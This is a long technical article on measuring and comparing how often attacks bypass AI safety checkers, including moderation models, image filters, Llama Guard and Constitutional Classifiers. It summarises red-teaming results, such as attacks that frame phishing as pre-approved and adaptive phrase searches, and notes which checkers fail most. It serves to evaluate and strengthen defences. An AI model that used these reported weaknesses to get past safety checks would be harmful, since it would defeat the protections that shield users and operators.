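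The selected outputs still matter for attack success rates, because a study that relied on StrongREJECT would count every one of them as a success. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which is the wrong way round for those counts. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls at each step from level 1 to level 5. If so, the two harmless levels must contain at least 40% of the outputs, which rules out 22%. So only about 22% of the selected outputs were harmful.

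The researchers corrected the attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that were truly harmful. In one comparison, the method that tried many variations fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. Each try gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 will flag about ten in 10,000 even when the attack never works.

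This correction is incomplete because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed. The corrected rates omit any harmful outputs among them, so they may be too low. Without those labels, a tester also can't estimate the TPR that the Rogan–Gladen correction requires. To use that correction, a tester should have people label a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged.

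The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the judge's false alarms are independent, but ten outputs with the same misleading feature are hardly better evidence than one. A judge can also miss the same harms as the checker, especially if both come from the same family of models, and the measured bypass rate will then be too low.

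### Decisions that change without an attack

Some checkers change their decision when they receive the same input again. Li and colleagues measured this flip rate by resending 200 moderation inputs, half of them harmful, twice each with no attack. Jev, the commercial checker that returns probabilities, changed 1.0% of its decisions. General-purpose language models doing the same job changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of theirs. On phishing emails, the rates were zero for Jev and between 1.5% and 5.2% for the language models.

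Jev's severity score changed on 75% of the repeated moderation inputs, but rarely by enough to cross a threshold and change the decision. If an operator moved the threshold to a value near many of the scores, the flip rate could rise sharply.

Random flips in a checker's verdicts can look like successful attacks. Li and colleagues point out that an attack success rate of 5% is uninformative for a checker with an 8% flip rate. The comparison is rough, however, because their attack success rate counts only harmful inputs that went from flagged to passed, while their flip rate also counts changes in the other direction, changes on harmless inputs, and changes between blocking an input and sending it for review.

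A closer comparison would resend the blocked harmful inputs unaltered and count how many pass. Suppose a checker blocks 80 harmful inputs, then passes 4 of them when the tester resends them unaltered and 6 when the tester attacks them. The attack success rate is 7.5%, but 5% passed when resent without an attack, and the difference of two inputs could easily be chance.

Sending each input only once before the attack also creates a bias. The checker will block by chance some inputs that it usually passes, and these are the most likely to pass next time, even if the alteration has no effect. Testers can avoid this by running every input several times, both before and after the alteration, and comparing the average pass rates.

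### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true bypass rate. If testers repeated the experiment many times with new inputs from the same source, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

The case of zero bypasses is the easiest to work out. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent inputs is (1 − p)^200. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so zero bypasses in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of inputs. (A two-sided Wilson interval, described below, has a slightly higher upper limit of 1.9%.)

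Li and colleagues report several results of zero bypasses with an interval of 0 to 0. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the rate varies. If every observed result is a block, every new sample also contains only blocks, so the interval has no width. Jev had flagged 79 harmful requests before the attacks, and zero bypasses in 79 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%.

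The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, also shrinks to 0 to 0 when a test finds no bypasses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Low bypass rates are a harder case. With a true rate of 1% and 100 inputs, a tester will see no bypasses 37% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate.

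Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For x bypasses in n inputs, the 95% Wilson interval is:

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

In the SC-Pro image-editing test, 5 of 61 attacked inputs got past the circular variant, a rate of 8.2%. The Wilson interval runs from 3.6% to 17.8%, while the textbook formula gives 1.3% to 15.1%. The true rate could plausibly be twice the measured one, so the textbook formula's upper limit is too low for an operator worried about how bad the rate could be.

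The choice of denominator also affects the interval. In the invented example, Checker A's attack success rate of 10% is based on only 30 blocked inputs, which gives a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 25.6%. When a checker misses more of the unaltered harmful inputs, fewer blocked inputs remain for testing the attack, so its effect is measured less precisely.

### Testing two checkers on the same inputs

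When two checkers receive the same inputs, the tester should compare their decisions input by input. McNemar's test does this using only the inputs on which the checkers disagree, because inputs that both pass or both block don't help to show which is better. If the checkers are equally good, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree.

Suppose checker A passes 40 of 200 attacked inputs and checker B passes 28. Those totals could come from very different sets of decisions:

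| | Mostly shared failures | Mostly separate failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 26 | 8 |
| Only A passes | 14 | 32 |
| Only B passes | 2 | 20 |
| Both block | 158 | 140 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if equally good | 0.4% | 13% |

When the checkers share most of their failures, the 14-to-2 split is strong evidence that checker B is better. The 32-to-20 split, where most failures are separate, could easily be chance. A test that uses only the totals gives about 11% in both cases, so it would miss the clear difference in the left-hand column.

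Published totals are occasionally enough for a paired test. On the 61 original image-editing attacks, SC-Pro's spherical variant passed 15 and its circular variant passed 5. If the spherical variant also passed all 5 of those, the attacks that only one variant passed split 10 to 0, and the chance of a split this uneven by luck is 0.2%. If the two variants passed none of the same attacks, the split is 15 to 5, and the chance is about 4%. The difference on this set is therefore unlikely to be luck, whatever the overlap.

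Yet the Wilson intervals for the two variants overlap (15.5% to 36.7% and 3.6% to 17.8%). Li and colleagues treat overlapping intervals as a sign that the sample can't distinguish two systems. That rule is too strict even for independent samples, and more so when every system receives the same inputs, as in their study. Some of the differences they treat as inconclusive may therefore be real.

A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%. The benchmark had only 43. The calculation treats the groups of attacks as unrelated, so a paired test might need fewer. Shaw also uses a stricter significance threshold when comparing several defences, because each extra comparison raises the chance that at least one will look significant by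 luck.

McNemar's test doesn't show how large the difference is. Bowyer and colleagues recommend estimating the difference with a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing, because they found that the usual paired intervals are too narrow in small tests.

### Variants of a prompt and random seeds

All these calculations assume independent inputs, but attacked sets often contain many variants of a few requests. If a checker catches one variant, it will probably catch others like it. A rough way to allow for this is to calculate an effective sample size:

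effective number of inputs = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between the results for variants of the same request. With 20 requests, 10 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 inputs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If none of them bypassed the checker, the true bypass rate could still be up to about 8%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 were independent.

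Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard adjustment for grouped questions still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did better. Using more requests with fewer variants of each would also help, and would take no more compute.

Repeated runs with different random seeds raise the same issue. For example, SC-Pro's bypass rate of 18.67% comes from 200 attacked prompts run three times each. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives an interval of about 15.8% to 22.0%. If each prompt gave the same result every time, the repeats would add no information, and the interval for 200 inputs would be about 13.9% to 24.6%. The right width lies between these two, depending on how often a prompt's result changed from run to run.

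Fiedler advises researchers to state which sources of randomness an interval covers. The spread between three seeds shows how much the rate would change if someone reran the same prompts, but not if they used new ones. It also leaves out variation in the attack search, which can find different attacked inputs when it starts from a different seed. Testers who want to include that variation have to repeat the search, which takes another week of computing per repeat for a slow attack like the one on SC-Pro.

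## Comparing one checker with another

Knowing two bypass rates precisely isn't enough to tell which checker is better, because the rates may measure different things or an error may affect only one of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make it reasonable to compare attack success rates, and the same conditions apply to bypass rates.

### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

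A measured bypass rate is an estimate of a true rate, and conceptual coherence means that the two checkers' true rates are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, even with thousands of patients. Comparing one checker's bypass rate after 100 tries with another's after a single try is the same mistake.

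To define the true rate, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test set represents, and what the attacker knows and may do. The definition of success also has to be relevant to safety. Accurately measuring how often a system's answers contain an unrelated word, such as "hibiscus", would not help anyone judge how safe the system is.

Measurement validity means that the measured rates reflect the quantities they are supposed to measure. It can fail when harmless prompts are labelled as harmful, or when a judge makes more mistakes on one system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two of Anthropic's language models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the order reversed. Using the same judge for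 both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Some testing doesn't need to meet either condition. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, often aims only to show that a failure is possible. One harmful picture that gets past a checker proves that the checker has a gap, whatever the bypass rate is. The conditions become necessary when someone uses failure counts to conclude that one checker is safer than another.

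### Why 82% against 30% doesn't show that Q16 is easier to attack

Park and colleagues tested three existing checkers on pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same prompts. These are the bypass rates without SC-Pro:

| Checker | Clean | SneakyPrompt | I2P (written by people) | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 98.67% | 67.33% | 48.67% | 30.33% |
| MHSC | 98.83% | 63.00% | 50.83% | 19.50% |
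| Q16 | 91.50% | 72.67% | 83.83% | 82.17% |

Q16 and the built-in checker differ in policy, threshold and relation to the attack, and the table has no unaltered versions of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. The gap between the two checkers in the last column therefore may not mean that Q16 is far easier to attack.

The thresholds and the origin of the attack can't explain the gap, because both should favor Q16. Q16 was the stricter checker on clean prompts. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier, loosening it to pass 98.67% of them would raise its bypass rate on the MMA-Diffusion set to about 96%. Park and colleagues made the attack against the built-in checker and then reused it on Q16.

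A difference in policy is a better explanation. The built-in checker compares each picture with 17 fixed concepts. Q16 is named after a question about whether material might be offensive or distressing, from a standard form for documenting data sets. A picture could match one of the 17 concepts without being offensive or distressing. If the checkers saw the same pictures, at least 52 in every 100 got past Q16 but not the built-in checker. Somebody would have to judge those pictures under a single written policy to find out how many were mistakes by Q16.

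Q16 may also be poor at spotting this kind of material even when it isn't disguised. It passed 83.83% of the I2P prompts, which no algorithm had tuned. That is almost the same as its rate on the MMA-Diffusion set, so the attack may have had no effect on Q16. Only a test on the unaltered requests would show whether it did.

The order is reversed for image editing, where Q16 passed 68.85% of the attacked inputs and the built-in checker passed 79.24%, though Q16 passed slightly more of the clean inputs. The gap on attacked inputs is only about 6 out of 61 and could easily be chance, but it does show that the order of the two checkers isn't settled for every kind of attack.

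Q16 still passed the most attacked prompts of the three checkers in all nine combinations of image generator and prompt set that Park and colleagues tried. An operator of one of these generators who wants to block such pictures shouldn't rely on Q16 alone at this setting, whatever the reason for its failures.

### Two defended checkers and two winners

Adding SC-Pro makes it harder to choose between the built-in checker and MHSC. With the version of SC-Pro that shifts the prompt's embedding in random directions, the built-in checker passed 88.67% of clean prompts and 18.67% of the SneakyPrompt set, while MHSC passed 97.50% and 38.67%. MHSC therefore blocks fewer prompts from ordinary users, but the built-in checker stops more attacks.

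Youden's J (the gap between the two bypass rates) and d′ (which tries to remove the effect of the threshold) disagree about which is better overall:

| Attacked set | J, built-in | J, MHSC | d′, built-in | d′, MHSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 70.0 points | 58.8 points | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| I2P | 76.3 points | 73.0 points | 2.37 | 2.65 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 85.8 points | 91.2 points | 3.12 | 3.49 |

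The built-in checker has the better J on two sets and MHSC on the third, while MHSC has the better d′ on all three. J compares the checkers at the settings Park and colleagues chose, and d′ estimates which one separates clean from attacked prompts better at any setting. Under the model behind d′, tightening the MHSC version until it passed 88.67% of clean prompts would lower its SneakyPrompt bypass rate to about 15%, slightly below the built-in version's 18.67%.

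That advantage is fragile, because the MHSC version blocked about 15 clean prompts in 600 runs, and blocking six more would have erased its lead on the SneakyPrompt set. The agreement across the three rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every row uses the same two clean rates. The practical way to settle the question is to re-tune both versions to the same clean bypass rate and run the attacks again.

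### Inputs chosen because they fooled one checker

A test set can favour one checker because of how researchers chose its inputs. Suppose checkers A and B each let through 300 of the same 1,000 attacked inputs, with 150 in common, so both have a bypass rate of 30%. If a researcher publishes only the 300 inputs that A let through, A's bypass rate on that set is 100% and B's is 50%. If the researcher had used B to select the inputs, the rates would be reversed.

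The SneakyPrompt set may have a mild form of this bias. If the search kept only prompts that got past a particular checker, the set is biased against that checker. New random noise would reduce the bias, because some prompts that got past the checker the first time would be caught the next.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on language models. They used an algorithm called AFLite to remove easy questions from four existing test sets. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, then discards the questions that most of the classifiers get right. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter and tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

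Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking also depended on which model was used as the filter. That model usually fell several places on the set it had filtered, and never rose. The weakest models hardly moved because they were already near the bottom.

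Part of the reshuffling is noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can change a model's rank. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports similar instability among language models that act as judges. Only two judges stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks, and small differences in agreement with human labels produced large changes in rank.

Filtering also changed the kind of question in the test. In two of the sets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed least on the questions that survived filtering. A test of checkers built this way would probably end up with more borderline requests, so the ranking would depend on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models at once, though this takes more computation and doesn't fix the labels. They also advise testing a wide range of models and never using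 the filter model to measure how hard the set is.

These experiments involved reading and reasoning tasks, so the size of the effect could differ for safety checkers. More recent work on safety shows that attacks are often specific to their target. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures triggered false alarms between 75.6% and 85.9% of the time on the checker they targeted, but at most 3.7% of the time on three others. If a benchmark used the pictures made against one of those checkers, that checker would come last by a huge margin, so which checker came last would depend on the choice of target.

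Attacks on language models also transfer poorly, at least in some settings. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models that authorise payments. Of the 83 attacks that defeated any model, 43 defeated exactly one and none defeated more than five. *CounterSteer* (2026) used submissions to a public attack competition in which some teams sent the same text to two models behind the same defence. An attack that worked on one model worked on the other 14.3% of the time. That rate ranged from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence, so a tester cannot use a single transfer rate to correct a biased comparison.

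Question selection can raise a system's score as well as lower it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused, which might make those families look safer than others. To check for this bias, the paper compared the exact model versions used for filtering with other versions from the same family, and the five families with three models from elsewhere. The five families scored higher, which the paper attributes to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. That is plausible, but three outside models are too few to rule out a bias.

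Choosing the best result creates another bias, the winner's curse. Suppose ten checkers all have a true bypass rate of 30%, and each is tested on a separate set of 200 attacked inputs. By luck alone, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 25%, and quoting it overstates how good that checker is. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies this bias on public leaderboards by choosing models on a random half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. A tester can use the same method to choose among checkers or among settings of a single checker. The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving a test set makes it about 1.4 times as large.

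### The same inputs or the same effort

A tester can run two checkers on the same attacked inputs to see how each handles that collection of attacks. To find out which checker is harder to beat, the tester can give an attacker the same budget against each and let the attacker adapt the inputs to each one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, explain why one result doesn't predict the other. An attack tuned to pass a filter for odd-looking text will read fluently, but fluency doesn't help it get past a checker that looks at meaning. Each checker could therefore stop attacks made for the other and still miss attacks made for it.

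Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna-7B and attacked each with full knowledge of how it worked. Without any safeguard, the main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A trained classifier cut this to 3%, and no other safeguard came close to stopping the attack. When they switched to an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, the classifier let through 19%, even though this attack had one thirtieth of the search budget. Two papers that used different attacks could therefore report rates of 3% and 19% for the same classifier.

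A checker can perform well on clean prompts and still fail under attack. One of the seven safeguards, a probe, separated harmful from harmless prompts well when there was no attack, with an AUROC of 0.93, but blocked none of the attacked prompts.

Attack searches also vary from run to run. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, it succeeded on noticeably different requests each time (the correlation between the runs was 0.62). If a tester runs one search against each of two checkers, some requests will get past only one of them for reasons unrelated to the checkers.

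### A controlled comparison of eight systems

Li and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison of this kind, giving every system mostly the same inputs. They tested Jev, the commercial checker that returns probabilities, against five general-purpose language models doing the same job and two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The language models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and three versions of GLM.

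The study covered four tasks:

- moderating harmful requests
- detecting instructions hidden in the results of a software tool
- choosing an AI agent's next action
- detecting phishing emails

The comparison used 50 attack variants from 13 families and made 64,478 calls. Most conditions had 100 cases. Every system received the same content in its own input format, and its answers were converted into decisions to pass, review or block under one written policy. The two classifiers were included only where a single yes-or-no answer was enough.

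This design removes several of the problems in SC-Pro's table. All the systems had the same policy, and the study measured each one on unaltered harmful inputs before attacking it. But the study didn't equalise the clean bypass rates. For moderation, the policy blocks a request when the probability of harm reaches 0.70. Jev calculates that probability, while the language models generate a number as text, so the same threshold can be stricter for one system than for another.

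The moderation results show how much this matters. Each count below is out of 100 requests, and "flagged" includes requests sent for human review. The two right-hand columns are calculated by assuming that any request missed before the attack is also missed after it. The shorter attack is the main attack with part of it removed.

| Checker | Harmless, flagged | Harmful, missed with no attack | Flags undone by the main attack | Harmful, passed under the main attack | Harmful, passed under the shorter attack |
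|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 27 | 21 | 9% | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 21 | 56% | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 19 | 54% | 63 | 65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | 12 | 25% | 34 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 19 | 28% | 42 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 11 | 15% | 24 | 40 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra are the easiest to compare because each flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests before the attack. Under the main attack, Jev missed 9% of the requests it had previously flagged, and GPT-6 Astra missed 56%. Including the 21 requests that each had missed before the attack, about 28 harmful requests got past Jev and about 65 got past GPT-6 Astra.

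Some of that 37-point gap comes from Jev's strictness, since it also flagged 27 harmless requests while GPT-6 Astra flagged 15. By the normal-distribution model's estimate, making GPT-6 Astra strict enough to flag 27 would reduce its total from 65 to about 49, leaving Jev about 21 points ahead. This estimate is rough, and the probabilities a language model writes may be too coarse to allow that setting.

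Li and colleagues conclude that Jev is the hardest of the systems to fool on moderation, but the comparison with GLM-5.1 is less clear. Under the main attack, GLM-5.1 let through about 24 harmful requests compared with Jev's 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it flagged fewer than half as many harmless requests as Jev. All three GLM models scored higher than Jev on Youden's J under this attack.

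But the main attack isn't the strongest one against the GLM models. The shorter version gets about 40 requests past GLM-5.1 and makes no difference against Jev. An attacker would use whichever version works better on each system, so 28 requests would get past Jev and about 40 would get past GLM-5.1. J, which also accounts for false alarms, is then almost the same for both, at 45 points for Jev and 48 for GLM-5.1. Jev stops more attacks, while GLM-5.1 raises fewer false alarms. GLM-5.1 is also much slower, with a median of 24 seconds per decision compared with 0.7 for Jev.

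Jev's confidence was low on all seven requests that the main attack got past it, so an operator who sends uncertain cases to a person would catch them. The study has no comparable figure for the other systems. However, the shorter attack lowered Jev's average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the policy's limit of 2.0. Li and colleagues warn that a slightly stronger attack or a slightly different threshold would remove Jev's resistance. Loosening Jev to reduce its false alarms would probably weaken it too.

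Many of the passes in the table may also have been correct, because the main attack changes what the message asks for.

Jev's advantage largely disappears on phishing. Before any attack, it detected 62% of the phishing emails, about the same as the two GPT models (64% and 61%) and well below the GLM models (77% to 81%). All six checkers flagged at most 1% of legitimate emails, so differences in false alarms don't explain the gap.

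Attacks that present the email as already approved had no effect on Jev in moderation. On phishing, the strongest of them undid 29% of Jev's detections, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's, 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 11% of the GLM models'. Counting those missed without the attack, about 56 or 57 of the 100 emails would get past Jev and each of the GPT models, and between 25 and 31 would get past each GLM model. Li and colleagues designed this attack after seeing which simpler ones had worked on Jev, which should have put Jev at a disadvantage, but GPT-6 Astra did no better.

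The six main systems performed almost equally on the other two tasks. All of them detected between 95% and 98% of hidden instructions with no false alarms. When choosing the next action, none picked the attacker's option more than 1% of the time. But the probability Jev gave that option rose by 6.4 percentage points under attack, more than four times the largest rise for any language model. A tester who counted only decisions would rate Jev as safe as the others, although its probabilities make it seem the least stable. Li and colleagues can't tell whether Jev is easier to sway or only more sensitive to small changes near zero.

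An adaptive search added phrases one at a time from a pool of nine and kept those that helped. With 50 requests for each system, the search got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. When the search could use only each system's decision, the counts were 4 and 14, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But these results don't show that Jev is harder to beat. Most of the phrases came from attacks already known to work on language models, which favours Jev. The search also used the 50 flagged requests closest to each system's threshold, so the two systems were tested on different requests.

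The study has other limits. It tested one version of Jev and reached all the language models through one intermediary service. Every system ran in its default configuration, without extra protection. The finding that Jev does worse on tasks that call for an overall judgment comes from a single collection of English emails, so testing a second task of that kind could change it.

### A test for two published rates

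Before ranking two checkers on published bypass rates, a reader can ask these questions:

1. Do both rates count the same event, over the same kind of total and the same number of tries?
2. Did both checkers have the job of blocking every harmful input in the test?
3. Did both receive the same inputs, and did the testers choose those inputs without using either checker?
4. Do the checkers pass about the same share of the same harmless inputs?
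5. Did the attacker target both checkers with equal knowledge and effort, or neither?
6. Does each study report the bypass rate on the same harmful inputs without the attack?
7. If a judge decided which passes were harmful, did somebody measure its mistakes separately for each checker?
8. Is the difference too large to be chance?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the rates measure different things and can't be used to rank the checkers. If the answer to the third, fourth, fifth or seventh is no, the comparison may be biased, and the reader should work out which checker the bias helps. If it helps the checker that did worse, as the choice of attack did for Q16, the difference in rates may still be meaningful. Without the figure in the sixth question, the reader can tell which checker let more through but not which one the attack affected more. If the difference could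 be due to chance, ranking the checkers requires a larger test.

Comparing bypass rates from different test sets can make a worse checker look better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Llama Guard models detected between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts, so at least 78% got through. On a different test set, Lin and colleagues found that 48.7% of disguised harmful prompts got past Llama-Guard-3-8B. Suppose a new checker lets through 60% of the prompts in that second set. It would look better than Llama Guard if compared with the 78% figure, but it would be worse than Llama-Guard-3-8B on the same prompts.

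## Deciding on deployment and reporting the results

An operator choosing a checker needs to know how many harmless requests it will block and how many attacks it will let through in real use. Bypass rates alone aren't enough to work this out, because the counts also depend on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful or attacked. Attacks may make up half of a test set but only one in a thousand requests to a public service.

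### From rates to counts

Suppose an image service receives 1,000,000 requests. Of these, 0.1% are attacks like those in the SneakyPrompt set, and the rest are harmless. The rates that Park and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion would then give these counts, with SC-Pro shifting the prompt's embedding in random directions:

| Checker | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks passed | Share of blocks that are correct |
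|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in alone | 13,300 | 673 | 2.4% |
| MHSC alone | 11,700 | 630 | 3.1% |
| MHSC with SC-Pro | 25,000 | 387 | 2.4% |
| Built-in with SC-Pro | 113,200 | 187 | 0.7% |

Adding SC-Pro to the built-in checker stops about 487 more attacks but blocks about 99,900 more harmless requests. That is about 205 harmless requests blocked for each extra attack stopped, although the same change looked like a good trade in percentages.

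The last column comes from this formula:

share of blocks that are correct = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With SC-Pro, only about 813 of the built-in checker's 114,000 blocks are attacks. At one minute per block, staff would need 1,900 hours of review to find those attacks.

The clean bypass rate also understates how likely a user is to have a harmless request blocked over repeated use. If blocks are independent, a person who makes 20 harmless requests has a 24% chance of at least one block with the built-in checker alone, and a 91% chance with SC-Pro added.

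All of these results change with the base rate:

| Share of requests that are attacks | Extra harmless blocks per extra attack stopped | Share of blocks that are correct, with SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,055 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 205 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 20 | 7% |
| 10% | 2 | 44% |

Operators often don't know their base rate of attacks, and they can't estimate it well from the number of requests the checker blocks. The built-in checker with SC-Pro would block 11.40% of all requests at a base rate of 0.1%, and 11.33% with no attacks. A test on 200 clean prompts can't measure the false positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference. Having people label a random sample of real traffic works better, although 10,000 requests would contain only about ten attacks at a base rate of 0.1%.

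### What each error costs

To choose between two checkers, an operator has to compare the cost of blocking a harmless request with the cost of passing an attack. The expected cost per request is:

(1 − b) × f × cost of a wrong block + b × (1 − d) × cost of a passed attack

At a base rate of 0.1%, adding SC-Pro to the built-in checker lowers this cost only if a passed attack is more than 205 times as costly as a wrong block. If a wrong block costs the operator 10 cents in lost business, a passed attack would have to cost more than about $20. An operator might put the cost far higher than that for illegal images, but perhaps not for mildly embarrassing ones.

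That comparison leaves out MHSC. On its own, MHSC does slightly better than the built-in checker on both clean prompts and this attacked set, so it is a more sensible starting point. Adding SC-Pro to MHSC blocks about 55 more harmless prompts for each extra attack stopped. Switching from that combination to the built-in checker with SC-Pro blocks about 441 more for each extra attack stopped. An operator who would accept up to 205 wrong blocks to stop one attack should therefore choose MHSC with SC-Pro. The figure of 55 is uncertain because it depends on a difference of eight blocked prompts in 600 runs.

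The trade-off is worse when attackers adapt to the checker. SC-Pro lowers the bypass rate by only 33 percentage points on the prompts that Park and colleagues optimised against it. If all the attacks were of this kind, SC-Pro would block about 300 harmless inputs for each attack it stopped, up from 205.

These figures also count every attack that passes the checker as harmful. If only half of the extra attacks stopped would have produced a harmful picture, SC-Pro would prevent half as many harmful pictures with the same drawbacks. But the example leaves out ordinary harmful requests, and any that SC-Pro caught would count in its favour.

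Computing time matters as well. SC-Pro would take about 18,000 hours on a V100 processor to check a million requests, and SC-Pro-o would take about 700.

### Layered checkers

Many services use several checkers and block a request if any of them objects. An input must pass every layer, so adding a layer can only lower the bypass rate, for clean and attacked inputs alike. With two layers:

bypass rate of both = bypass rate of the first × share of those inputs that also pass the second

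If the checkers' errors are independent, the second term is the second checker's own bypass rate, and the two rates multiply. Two independent checkers as good as Stable Diffusion's built-in one would together pass 97.4% of clean prompts and 45.3% of attacked ones. Two copies that always made the same decision would pass 98.67% and 67.33%, the same as one copy. Ideally, the checkers would make the same mistakes on clean inputs, so that fewer users are affected, and different mistakes on attacked inputs.

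CuRSE-Bench gives some evidence on how much real layers overlap. Jang and colleagues ran its prompts through five image generators, each with a text checker and an image checker. The results below are for the benchmark's "controls", which are plainly harmful requests without hidden cultural meaning, so every rate should be low. The last column is the product of the two separate rates.

| Generator | Passed text checker | Passed image checker | Passed both | Expected if independent |
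|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 92.1% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| SD3.5-M | 92.1% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| SD3.5-LT | 92.1% | 91.4% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.1% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The results are close to what independent checkers would produce, but that is partly because both checkers block so little. The percentages fit a sample of 140 prompts. If that was the sample size, each checker blocked 11 prompts for SD3.5-M and the two together blocked 18, so four prompts were blocked by both. Independent checkers would share about one on average. For SD3.5-LT, they shared none. The text results are the same in every row, so the five rows aren't separate tests.

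Layering checkers helped even less with prompts that had a hidden cultural meaning. The text checker blocked 1.1% of them, the image checkers blocked 1.1% to 5.0%, and each pair blocked 2.2% to 5.6%. A third checker with the same gap in cultural knowledge would probably add little.

Sometimes an operator can estimate the value of adding a second checker without testing the two together. The combined bypass rate can't be higher than the lower of the two rates, or lower than their sum minus 100%. On the full set of culture-specific prompts, Llama Guard 4, a text checker from Meta, passed 45.6%, and Stable Diffusion's image checker passed 99.2%. Together they must pass between 44.8% and 45.6%, so the image checker adds almost no protection here. CuRSE-Bench contains no harmless prompts, so its results don't measure how often either checker would block ordinary users' harmless prompts.

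In a cascade, the first checker sends suspicious inputs to a second one instead of blocking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe that reads the model's internal activations monitors every conversation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 escalated cases.

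The first stage can raise many false alarms with little effect on users, but anything it misses never reaches the second. The choice of which checkers to combine also matters. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights on the test data, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

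### From a bypass to actual harm

An attack that passes one checker causes harm only if every later safeguard fails too. With a chatbot, the model has to comply, any output checker has to pass the answer, and the answer has to be useful to the attacker. The rate of harm per attack is the product of the probabilities of getting through each step, given that the attack got through the previous ones.

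An earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), measured some of these steps. The researchers trained an input checker and an output checker on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They invited outsiders to attack the system, then reran a random sample of the attackers' prompts with different protections in place. They used a language model to grade the answers, and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

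| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input checker | 2% |
| Safety training, input checker and output checker | 0.5% |

Even with no protection, about 84% of the prompts failed to get a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the checkers. An input checker that passed all of these prompts would have a bypass rate of 100%, but the attack success rate would be at most about 16%.

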